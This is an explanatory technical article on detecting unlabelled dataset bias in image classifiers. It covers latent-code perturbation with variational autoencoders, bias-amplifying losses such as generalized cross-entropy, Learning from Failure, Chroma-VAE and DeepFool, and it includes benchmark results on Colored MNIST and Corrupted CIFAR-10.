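# Finding unknown dataset bias by perturbing latent codes and decoding the results

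## Shortcuts in training data and images made from latent codes

An image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, learns to sort pictures into classes from labelled examples. These examples often contain regularities that have nothing to do with what defines a class. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a known case in chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so most models learned differences between the sources, such as the patient's pose, instead of the look of the lungs. A developer who already suspects the pose can test for it. A regularity that nobody has thought of is harder to find, and one family of methods tries to make it visible with a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture.

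Suppose that in a training set of handwritten digits, nearly every 7 is green and nearly every 2 is blue. An encoder network turns a picture of a green 7 into a list of numbers, its latent code. A decoder network turns the code back into a slightly blurred green 7, called the reconstruction. A classifier labels the code "7". The code is then changed just enough for the classifier to label it "2", and the decoder turns the changed code into a new picture. If the new picture shows a blue 7 with the same strokes, the classifier probably relies on colour. The viewer compares the new picture with the reconstruction rather than the original because the encoder and decoder blur both.

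In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) follow this procedure with two encoders, each producing a code of 100 numbers. For images of coloured digits, one code is meant to hold the digit's shape and the other its colour. They change only the colour code. A biased classifier, which they deliberately train to rely on the easy feature, reads this code. The method regularly changes the digit's colour and leaves its shape alone, though some of the pictures show no visible change.

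Here, shape is the signal attribute, the property that defines the class. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls it the intrinsic attribute. Colour is the bias attribute, which accompanies the label but does not define the class. A green 7 is a bias-aligned image because its colour points to the right label, and a blue 7 is a bias-conflicting one. A shortcut is a feature that a classifier uses and that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class.

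Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) define dataset bias formally in *Learning from Failure*. A dataset with label y is biased if it has another attribute a_b such that H(y | a_b) ≈ 0, and if some decision rule can read a_b off the image. H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. Bias-aligned images are those that the unintended rule classifies correctly. The purpose of the classifier, rather than the mathematics, determines which attribute is the signal.

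### Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10

Many experiments in this field use images to which the researchers deliberately added a bias, because they can then easily check whether a method has found it. Two such datasets appear often.

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, assigned a mean colour to each of the ten digits and drew the colour of every training image from a normal distribution around that mean. They controlled the strength of the bias by setting the variance between 0.02 (most biased) and 0.05. A higher variance weakens the bias because colour then predicts the digit less reliably. They gave each test image one of the ten mean colours at random.

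Nam and colleagues control the share of conflicting images instead. Each digit a_t has a partner colour g(a_t), and the training images follow

p(a_b | a_t) = p_align if a_b = g(a_t), and p_conflict / 9 for each of the other nine colours,

with p_align at 95, 98, 99 or 99.5 per cent and p_conflict making up the rest. At 99 per cent, any particular wrong colour falls on about one in 900 images of a digit. Lee and colleagues publish their counts: 54,751 aligned and 249 conflicting images in the version they label 0.5 per cent, 52,551 and 2,449 in the one they label 5 per cent. The true shares are about nine tenths of the labels, which is what one would expect if the recoloured images drew from all ten colours and a tenth of them got their own colour back. Vandenhirtz and colleagues extend the range to 10 and 20 per cent, while Müller and colleagues use a variant with only five colours for five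 groups of digits. The name alone does not fix the dataset.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as planes, birds and ships. The bias attribute is a type of image corruption, such as fog, frost, blur, noise or pixelation. Each class is paired with its own corruption, so in one version birds often appear in fog and ships are often pixelated. Nam and colleagues built two versions from different lists of ten corruptions. Lee and colleagues sampled their own ten corruptions and applied them at the highest of five severity levels. This is a harder test than coloured digits because heavy blur or noise also degrades the object that defines the class.

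### Correlation in the data and reliance in the classifier

A feature may strongly predict the label in a dataset without affecting a classifier trained on that dataset.

Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles of the two attributes. They trained a network on biased Colored MNIST to name the digit, then tested it on an unbiased set, in which every colour occurs equally often with every digit. Its accuracy was 50.34 per cent, against 96.41 per cent for the same kind of network trained on unbiased data. A network that used only colour would have scored about 10 per cent, so this one had also learned something about shape. They then trained a network to name the colour, making the digit the bias attribute. Its accuracy was 99.97 per cent, against 100 per cent after unbiased training. The association between colour and digit was equally strong in both cases, but it lowered accuracy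 much only when the task was to name the digit. The difference between the two tasks was larger on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Accuracy in naming the object was 22.72 per cent after biased training and 80.00 per cent after unbiased training, while the corresponding figures for naming the corruption were 98.34 and 99.62 per cent.

They argue that a bias attribute does harm when it is easier to learn than the signal attribute, and they call such a bias malignant and the harmless kind benign. The experiments fit this explanation, but the paper has no independent measure of "easier". Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who build on the same assumption, concede that the field still lacks a theoretical definition of it.

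The share of conflicting images also matters. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary classifiers without bias correction on unbiased test sets. Nam and colleagues' figures for Corrupted CIFAR-10 are for the first of their two versions of that dataset.

| Nominal share of conflicting images | Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues | Colored MNIST, Lee and colleagues | Colored MNIST, Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Vandenhirtz and colleagues |
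|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6 | 82.2 | 85.5 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| 2% | 62.3 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 52.1 | 59.4 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.5% | 35.3 | 35.2 | 43.7 | 17.9 | 23.1 | 22.3 |

Vandenhirtz and colleagues still measured 94.92 per cent accuracy on Colored MNIST when 20 per cent of the images were conflicting. At that share, colour predicts the digit four times out of five, and the classifier loses very little accuracy. The columns also differ by up to 11 points at the same nominal share of conflicting images. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to generating the dataset afresh for different random seeds, whereas the earlier papers varied only the network's starting weights. Comparisons between methods are therefore safest within a single paper.

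What a method can claim depends largely on whether it examines the dataset or a trained classifier. Müller and colleagues search a dataset for features that correlate with the label, and they describe such a correlation as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a shortcut. *Explaining in Style* (2021) starts from a given classifier and aims to explain what it has learned, whether or not that matches the true label. A classifier that researchers bias on purpose is good evidence that a network can easily learn a feature from the data, but a network trained normally on the same images may not use that feature.

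### What heatmaps leave out

The most common visual explanation of a classifier is the heatmap, an overlay that highlights the regions of a picture with the most weight in the answer. Heatmaps work well for a shortcut in a specific location, such as a source tag in the corner of a photograph. They are of little help with properties like size or colour, and as *Explaining in Style* points out, they can show where a change would affect the answer but not what the change would have to be. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the same criticism about pattern and texture.

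The green 7's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights its strokes is equally consistent with a classifier that uses shape and one that uses colour. Zoom and lighting are even harder to identify from a heatmap because they can alter the whole picture. In a comparison by Müller and colleagues, heatmaps hinted at a background shortcut in photographs of lemons but did not clearly reveal a gender shortcut in photographs of faces. A decoded picture can show a change of colour directly, provided a decoder that can draw it is available.

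### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that are trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which measures the difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one, for example as the mean squared difference between pixel values. This loss alone doesn't constrain the codes that lie between those of real pictures, so the decoder may turn them into nonsense, which is a serious problem for a method that works by changing codes.

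A variational autoencoder, or VAE, reduces it by making the code slightly random. For each latent dimension j the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. During training the code is z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, where ε_j is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, so the decoder has to rebuild the picture from anywhere in a small cloud around the mean. Training maximises

log p(x | z) − D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ).

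The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the picture x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler or KL term, which measures how far the cloud q(z | x) is from a standard normal distribution:

D_KL = ½ Σ_j ( μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j² ).

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 adds 2 units to it. The penalty draws the pictures' clouds towards a common centre, which leaves fewer gaps between them and makes neighbouring codes decode to similar pictures. After training, the mean usually serves as the latent code.

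The KL term and the reconstruction loss conflict, because a dimension whose mean is 0 and whose standard deviation is 1 for every picture contains no information about the pictures. How to weight them depends on the purpose. Müller and colleagues multiply the KL term by a factor between 1.25 and 10, depending on the dataset, so that separate dimensions are more likely to hold separate properties (a disentangled code). Vandenhirtz and colleagues multiply the reconstruction loss by 100 so that the decoded pictures closely match the originals.

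A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into pictures, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Each improves in response to the other. The generator acts as a decoder, but the basic design has no encoder, so editing a real photograph requires either training one or searching for a code whose picture matches the photograph. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) reviews both methods. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step and makes a picture by starting from pure noise. Its latent code usually has as many numbers as the picture, so it is not compressed, although latent diffusion models and diffusion autoencoders do use compressed codes.

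### Changing pixels and changing latent codes

Changing the pixels directly also flips the classifier's answer and is simpler because it needs no decoder, but the result explains very little. It is an adversarial example, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

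They trace the effect to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted at the time. If a classifier's output is a weighted sum w·x over n pixel values, shifting every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the output by ε Σ|w_i|, or ε times n times the average size of a weight. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If the average weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255 of its range, which nobody would notice, the output moves by 7.7. The shifts follow the signs of the weights, which need not form any recognisable shape, and the pattern usually looks like noise when amplified.

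Goldwasser and Hooker run the same kind of search on the latent code. With f for the classifier, G for the decoder and η for the step size, each step is

z ← z + η ∇_z f(G(z)).

By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to the code is J^T ∇_x f, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the code. A small step δz changes the picture by J δz. The MNIST VAE has 64 latent numbers and 784 pixels, so small steps from any given digit can change the picture in at most 64 independent directions out of 784. The decoder learned these directions by reconstructing digits, and they can't produce most patterns of scattered noise. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and the decoded steps lengthened the stroke at the top left until the classifier labeled it a 6. In another, a 4 turned into a 9 as its left prong curled over and grew.

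Researchers often describe this using the data manifold, the thin curved surface on which realistic images lie within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) isolates the effect by running the same attack twice on a photograph of a plane, once with each step confined to a local approximation of the manifold and once with each step kept off it. The off-manifold attack added low-level noise around the plane, while the on-manifold attack changed the plane's colour and shortened its wings, making it more like a bird. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) likewise found that adversarial changes along the manifold of printed letters were transformations of the letter, though on faces the quality of its generative model limited the results.

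Perturbing a latent code still does not guarantee a visible and meaningful change. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary gradient steps can leave the manifold because they treat the latent space as flat, although the decoder stretches it unevenly. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and a powerful generator can produce them, changing the classifier's answer without changing anything a person would name. If that is right, a latent code protects against adversarial changes largely because its decoder cannot draw them. This protection should weaken as decoders improve, although a poor decoder produces visible artefacts.

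## Training a classifier to capture a bias nobody has labelled

A decoded perturbation can show only the features its classifier uses. An ordinary classifier trained on Colored MNIST uses both colour and shape, so a change that flips its prediction may alter either or both. A classifier that uses almost nothing but colour would show the colour bias more clearly. Anyone with colour labels could train one directly, but when nobody has identified the bias, the only labels are for the digits, and colour and shape both predict them. To favour colour without colour labels, the methods in this section rely on the assumption that a harmful bias attribute is easier to learn than the signal attribute.

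### What "easier to learn" means

The assumption comes from the experiment in which Nam and colleagues swapped the roles of colour and digit. They also tracked the training loss, the error that training reduces, separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. When the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned images fell quickly to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose before it fell. With the roles swapped, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The order of learning therefore shows which attribute is easier to learn, but plotting the two curves requires knowing which images conflict with the bias.

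*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in medical images whose source correlates with the diagnosis. A network trained to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs quickly learned the source of the image, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the diagnosis.

Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, define ease by gradients. In their one-pixel problem, every MNIST training image carries its class in its top row: for class k, they set the kth pixel of that row to a fixed value. A network can then learn the class from the strokes of the digit or from a single pixel. During training they tracked the gradient ratio

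GR = ‖∂L/∂z₊‖₂ / ‖∂L/∂z₋‖₂,

where L is the training loss, z₋ stands for the few pixels that encode the class, and z₊ for all the others. Below 1, the loss responds more strongly to the coding pixels than to the rest of the image. The ratio started above 1 and dropped below it after about 230 training steps. The network's test accuracy was no better than chance.

The ratio's high starting value means little, because the norm in the numerator covers about 774 pixels and the one in the denominator about ten. If every pixel had a gradient of the same size, the ratio would be nearly 9. That makes the later crossing more impressive, since about ten pixels came to outweigh all the others together. But the experiment is an extreme case, because the code in the top row is correct for every training image, so the network can classify them all without learning the strokes.

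Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) give a third definition in *Chroma-VAE*. They argue that networks prefer shortcuts because a shortcut takes very little information to store and still predicts the label. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, after pasting a small blue square onto about 90 per cent of the blond images. They then froze the classifier and trained a decoder to rebuild the portraits from its hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the square in sharp detail but not the faces, and it gave the portraits with a square much the same generic face. They also compared hidden layers of 128, 32 and 4 units, and found that the smaller the layer, the more the classifier's heatmaps concentrated on the square.

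Early learning, strong gradients and small information content may not always identify the same attribute. The training schemes below depend mainly on early learning.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the labelled class. Its gradient is −(1/p)∇p, so images with a low p have the most weight. On a biased dataset these are the conflicting images, and they gradually make the classifier learn something about shape. A classifier meant to stay biased needs a loss that reduces their influence.

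Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, developed such a loss for another problem, training sets that contain wrong labels. It is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. Its gradient is −p^(q−1) ∇p, the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. An image with a wrong label tends to keep a low p, so its weight stays small. Nam and colleagues use the same loss to train a biased classifier, with images that conflict with the bias taking the place of mislabelled ones.

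With q = 0.7, an image whose labelled class gets probability 0.9 from the classifier has a weight of 0.93, and an image at 0.1 has a weight of 0.20. These weights multiply the cross-entropy gradients. The gradient on the labelled class's score has magnitude 1 − p, so before weighting it is nine times as large for the image at 0.1 as for the one at 0.9. The weights reduce this ratio to about two. A conflicting image has a smaller weighted gradient than the image at 0.9 only when its probability falls much further, for example to 0.01. Conflicting images are also rare, which helps to keep the classifier biased.

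At the start of training, a ten-class classifier gives every class a probability near 0.1, so all images have about the same weight and the loss does not favour colour over shape. The loss then amplifies whichever attribute the classifier learns first. If that attribute were shape, the classifier would end up relying on shape, and nothing in the training would reveal the mistake.

Setting q = 1, which gives the mean absolute error, would suppress conflicting images even more but make training very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, Zhang and Sabuncu reached at most 38.29 per cent accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data with this loss, whereas cross-entropy reached 39.92 per cent after seven passes. Later work on bias adopted their value of q = 0.7 without tuning it.

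The choice of loss strongly affects what the classifier learns. On Colored MNIST with 1 per cent conflicting images, Nam and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier classified about half of the conflicting images correctly, while one trained with generalized cross-entropy did little better than random guessing on them. Both reached 100 per cent on aligned images. The second classifier had learned colour and hardly any shape, which makes it suitable for visualising the bias.

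### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues wanted an accurate classifier rather than pictures of the bias. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains a biased network and a debiased one side by side and uses the mistakes of the first to choose what the second should concentrate on. Each image x with label y has a relative difficulty score

W(x) = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B and CE_D are the cross-entropies of the biased and the debiased network. The debiased network's loss on the image is multiplied by this score. Suppose that the debiased network is still undecided and gives two images a probability of 0.5 each. If the biased network gives the first image 0.1, its score is 0.77. If it gives the second 0.9, the score is 0.13. Because single losses fluctuate, the method smooths them with a moving average before it computes the score.

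When 0.5 per cent of the images conflicted with the bias, this method raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 35.34 to 63.39 per cent for Colored MNIST and from 17.93 to 31.66 per cent for Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group DRO, which uses bias labels to improve results on the group of images classified least accurately, reached 59.67 and 29.26 per cent. The method also raised accuracy on photographs, from 70.25 to 84.24 per cent for naming hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the bias attribute, and from 51.85 to 62.98 per cent for recognising six actions, each tied to a typical place, such as climbing to rock walls.

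When the researchers trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. On Colored MNIST with 1 per cent conflicting images, the debiased network's score fell from 74.01 to 49.90 per cent, no better than ordinary training. A partly biased network evidently does not pick out the conflicting images well enough.

Reweighting also cannot add variety that the data lack. Lee and colleagues found that a network learned more from a few conflicting images per training step drawn from a varied pool than from many drawn from a small pool. Their method, DisEnt, creates new conflicting examples by mixing the codes of different images.

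### Two encoders, two classifiers and one decoder

Learning from Failure produces a biased classifier but no way to see what it has learned. Vandenhirtz and colleagues add a VAE with separate codes for the signal and the bias. They call their method Signal is Harder, and train all of its parts together:

1. A signal encoder produces the code z_s and a bias encoder the code z_b. For Corrupted CIFAR-10 each code has 512 numbers, rather than the 100 used for Colored MNIST.
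2. An unbiased classifier predicts the label from z_s and a biased classifier predicts it from z_b. Each is a single linear layer.
3. The decoder receives both codes, joined end to end, and rebuilds the image.

The biased classifier uses generalized cross-entropy. The unbiased one uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each image weighted by

(1 − p_b)^q,

where p_b is the probability that the biased classifier gives to the correct label. The formula comes from the focal loss, which makes a classifier concentrate on examples that it gets wrong itself. Here the errors are those of the other classifier. With q = 0.7, an image at p_b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93 in the biased classifier's training and 0.20 in the unbiased one's. At p_b = 0.1 the two weights are reversed. The researchers treat the weight as a constant when they compute gradients, so the unbiased classifier's loss cannot change the biased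 classifier through it.

These weights come close to balancing a strongly biased dataset only when the biased classifier is extremely confident. In the version of Colored MNIST with 249 conflicting and 54,751 aligned images, the two groups have equal total weight only when p_b is about 0.9995 on the aligned images and near zero on the conflicting ones. Generalized cross-entropy helps because it lets the biased classifier grow confident about colour.

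The relative difficulty score differs from the weight (1 − p_b)^q late in training. If both classifiers give an aligned image a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.5, because it compares two equally small losses, while the weight is 0.04. The weight also has a simpler formula and needs no moving average.

The reconstruction loss does not determine which code holds which attribute, because the decoder receives both codes, so separating the attributes depends on the two classification losses. These push z_b to encode colour and z_s to encode shape, but some shape information can remain in z_b, and changing z_b may then also change the digit.

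### Accuracy on the two benchmarks

Vandenhirtz and colleagues reran the earlier methods on their own versions of the datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on unbiased test sets. The column "with difficulty score" shows results for their model with the weight from Learning from Failure in place of (1 − p_b)^q.

| Dataset and share of conflicting images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | DisEnt | Signal is Harder, with difficulty score | Signal is Harder |
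|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 20% | 94.92 | 70.18 | 90.94 | 80.15 | 85.24 |
| Colored MNIST, 10% | 91.24 | 81.99 | 89.12 | 86.13 | 85.35 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 85.48 | 81.18 | 85.54 | 84.10 | 86.14 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 73.28 | 76.97 | 82.38 | 79.38 | 83.80 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 59.41 | 68.91 | 76.33 | 74.22 | 80.03 |
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 43.70 | 60.42 | 63.98 | 64.17 | 71.63 |
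| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 20% | 67.57 | 64.50 | 60.99 | 64.09 | 66.75 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 10% | 57.11 | 59.29 | 53.47 | 56.89 | 61.26 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 46.89 | 55.77 | 46.40 | 51.25 | 55.63 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 34.90 | 47.26 | 36.98 | 38.22 | 43.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 28.22 | 39.39 | 31.22 | 31.64 | 35.17 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 22.26 | 30.04 | 31.97 | 24.59 | 27.30 |

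On Colored MNIST, the method compares best with its competitors when conflicting images are rarest. When they make up 0.5 per cent of the images, it reaches 71.63 per cent accuracy, against 63.98 for DisEnt, the next best method. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it leads only when the share is 10 per cent. At 2 per cent and below, Learning from Failure beats it by about three to four points, and at 0.5 per cent DisEnt does too. It still improves on ordinary training, but by only five points at 0.5 per cent.

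The last two columns isolate the effect of the weighting. Using (1 − p_b)^q adds about four points on average on each dataset, and results vary less between runs. The exception is Colored MNIST at 10 per cent, where the difficulty score does slightly better.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues write that including the VAE reduces accuracy in exchange for interpretability. The column with the difficulty score allows a rough check, because that model uses the same weighting as Learning from Failure but adds the VAE. It is less accurate than Learning from Failure at every share on Corrupted CIFAR-10, by nine points at 2 per cent, but more accurate at every share on Colored MNIST. Accuracy therefore drops only on the harder images. This may be because codes that must also reproduce a noisy or blurred photograph are less useful to the classifier, though the two models may also differ in other ways. On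 Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two codes also remained too entangled for the decoded pictures to be useful.

### When conflicting images are common, or absent

On Colored MNIST with 10 or 20 per cent conflicting images, ordinary training beat every method designed to remove the bias. Vandenhirtz and colleagues conclude that the easy-to-learn assumption probably does not hold for these training sets. At these shares, a classifier that uses only colour still has a large loss, which ordinary training can reduce by learning shape. Training also pushes the biased classifier to learn shape, though less strongly, and as it does, its errors become a less reliable guide to which images conflict. The unbiased classifier gives little weight to most of the aligned images, which contain most of the examples of handwriting.

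If this account is right, how easy colour is to learn depends on how reliably it predicts the label in a given dataset. But the accuracies are also consistent with another explanation. Colour may still be easier to learn when 20 per cent of images are conflicting, but reduce accuracy so little that reweighting does more harm than good. The biased classifier's accuracy on conflicting images would help to decide between the two. Someone looking for an unknown bias does not know the share of conflicting images, so they cannot tell in advance whether the method suits the data.

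A more recent comparison, in *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025), covers the whole range from no shortcut to a perfect one. It uses a two-class version of Colored MNIST. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, and every digit is red or green. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most about 75 per cent. In the test set, the link between colour and label is reversed. When colour and label agreed in half of the training images, so that there was no shortcut, ordinary training scored 73.8 per cent and Learning from Failure 58.5. At 70 per cent agreement the scores were 66.7 and 64.3, and at 90 per cent they were 27.3 and 69.6. At 100 per cent both methods scored zero, since there were no images left to emphasise in which colour and label disagreed.

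This dataset doesn't separate how easily a feature is learned from how well it predicts the labels. At 90 per cent agreement, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a classifier may rely on colour simply because it is the better predictor. At 70 per cent, shape predicts better, and ordinary training already does fairly well. The results show where Learning from Failure helps, but they are weak evidence that colour is inherently easier to learn.

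On photographs, Pal and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and bias attribute that a classifier handles worst. For hair colour in CelebA, Learning from Failure raised it from 47.2 to 77.2 per cent when the classifier was pretrained and the training set contained images that conflicted with the bias. In a separate experiment without any such images, it scored 25.31 per cent, against 27.51 for ordinary training. It also brought no gain on tissue slides from several hospitals, where the bias lies in staining and scanner settings, scoring 80.77 per cent on slides from unseen hospitals, against 81.63 for ordinary training.

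### Chroma-VAE: a small code for the shortcut

Chroma-VAE, the method of Yang and colleagues, does not need conflicting images. Its single encoder produces a code with two parts, z₁ and z₂. The decoder uses both parts to rebuild the picture, while a classifier trained at the same time uses only z₁. If the shortcut takes little information to store and predicts the label well, the classification loss should make the encoder store it in z₁. The reconstruction loss then makes the encoder store most of the remaining content in z₂. Afterwards the researchers freeze the encoder and train a second classifier on z₂ alone. The first classifier serves as the biased classifier, and the small size of z₁ encourages it to rely on the shortcut, as generalized cross-entropy does in the other schemes.

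Replacing one part of the code with random noise and decoding the result shows what the other part holds. For a portrait with the blue square, keeping z₁ produced faces of different people, all with the square. Keeping z₂ produced faces very like the original, some with the square and some without. On the two-class Colored MNIST, keeping z₁ preserved the colour and keeping z₂ preserved the digit. The best setting there gave z₁ eight of the code's 32 numbers. When z₁ was larger, it also captured the digit.

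On the test set with reversed colours, the second classifier scored 72.4 per cent, close to the ceiling of 75. The classifier on z₁ scored 14.5 per cent and an ordinary one 17.8. Using a VAE was not enough to prevent the bias, as a classifier using codes from a VAE trained without the labels scored 11.4 per cent.

Raising the weight of the KL term lowered accuracy from 72.4 per cent at a weight of 1 to 62.8 at 10 and 49.4 at 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that a penalty favouring independent dimensions cannot separate colour from digit, because both correlate with the label and hence with each other.

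In CelebA without any conflicting images, worst-group accuracy for blond hair rose from 29.4 to 54.4 per cent. On chest X-rays from two sources it rose from 10.3 to 57.8 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 85.0 to 59.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the VAE, which misses some of the detail that distinguishes pneumonia. They also expect difficulties with shortcuts that contain a lot of information, such as an entire background.

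Pal and colleagues confirmed the second concern on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background, land or water, is the bias attribute. Without conflicting images, Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy was 11.21 per cent, against 23.85 for ordinary training. They also found that Chroma-VAE's advantage largely disappears when the second classifier is a logistic regression or a small neural network. The best Colored MNIST result had come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a code by the training codes closest to it. They attribute the difference to z₂ still containing the shortcut at a reduced scale. Such a small trace barely changes the distances between codes, but a classifier with adjustable weights can magnify it. The decoded pictures might also not show it, because full-sized noise in z₁ would hide a faint trace of colour in z₂.

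## The smallest latent change that flips the biased classifier

Vandenhirtz and colleagues look for the smallest change to the bias code after which the biased classifier no longer predicts the correct label. If the change is too small, the decoded picture looks just like the reconstruction, but a change that is too large may alter the digit along with its colour, and a viewer who doesn't know the bias cannot tell which difference matters. They reason that a viewer has to treat every visible change as a possible bias, so the picture should contain no unnecessary ones.

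They compute this move with DeepFool, an algorithm from research on adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed it to measure a classifier's robustness, which they defined as the length of the smallest change to an image that alters its label. A search that returns needlessly long changes overestimates the classifier's robustness. DeepFool found much shorter changes than the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. On GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, DeepFool's average change was 0.19 per cent of the length of the image (treated as a list of pixel values), against 4.7 per cent for the older attack. Changes as small as DeepFool's are very hard to see, which did not matter for measuring robustness, but when the algorithm is applied to a latent code, it has to produce a change that a person can see.

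### The step for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two classes, 7 and 2, that reads a code z and computes the score

f(z) = w · z + b.

The classifier predicts 7 when the score f(z) is positive and 2 when it is negative. Codes with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Adding a change r to the code z moves it to the boundary if w · r = −f(z).

Any such r has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles adds nothing to w · r but makes r longer, so the shortest solution has none of it and r = c w for some number c. Substituting gives c‖w‖² = −f(z), and therefore

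r = −f(z) w / ‖w‖².

Its length is |f(z)| / ‖w‖.

Suppose w = (3, 4), the offset b is −5, and a green 7 has the code z = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and ‖w‖² is 25, so r = −(8/25)(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). This change is 8/5 = 1.6 units long. The new code is (2.04, −0.28), and its score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0.

The classifier's confidence does not determine this length. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 80 but leaves r unchanged. A biased classifier can therefore become extremely confident during training without its codes moving any further from the boundary, so high confidence does not guarantee a visible change.

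The shortest step can also change more than one property. If the first number in the example controlled colour and the second carried a little information about the digit's shape, r would change the shape number by 1.28 and the colour number by only 0.96. Minimising the L2 norm (ordinary length) spreads the change over every number that the classifier uses, in proportion to each number's weight. The method works well only if the biased classifier gives little weight to anything but the bias attribute.

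### Curved boundaries, several classes and a small overshoot

A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool repeats the step. Each time, it approximates the network linearly at the current point, using the gradient as w, and moves to where that approximation is zero. With one input number, this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. For the score x² − 1, starting at x = 3, the first three steps lead to 1.667, 1.133 and 1.008. The label has still not changed, because the boundary is at 1.

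To cross the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. The total change grows from −1.992 to −2.032, and x ends at 0.968, just past it. The overshoot is also necessary in the linear example, because a score of exactly 0 is a tie. Multiplying r by 1.02 brings the score to −0.16, and the answer becomes 2.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and do not claim that it finds the smallest change. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds that the smallest change must meet the boundary at a right angle, which DeepFool's may not, and proposes an extra projection step to correct this. This matters less in *Signal is Harder*, whose biased classifier is a single linear layer on the bias code, so the boundary between any two classes is flat and one step reaches it by the shortest route.

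With ten classes, however, the two-class step may not be enough. Each class k has its own score f_k and weight vector w_k. If y is the current class, the distance to the boundary with class k is

|f_k(z) − f_y(z)| / ‖w_k − w_y‖,

and DeepFool moves to the nearest boundary. Let the green 7 have a score of 9 for class 7, 6 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, with the weight vectors (1.5, 2), (0, 0) and (−1.5, −2). The gap between 7 and 2 is 8 and their weights differ by (3, 4), as before, so their boundary is 1.6 units away. The boundary with class 1 is only 3/2.5 = 1.2 units away. DeepFool would go there, and for a linear classifier it would arrive in one step, because no other boundary can lie in front of the nearest one.

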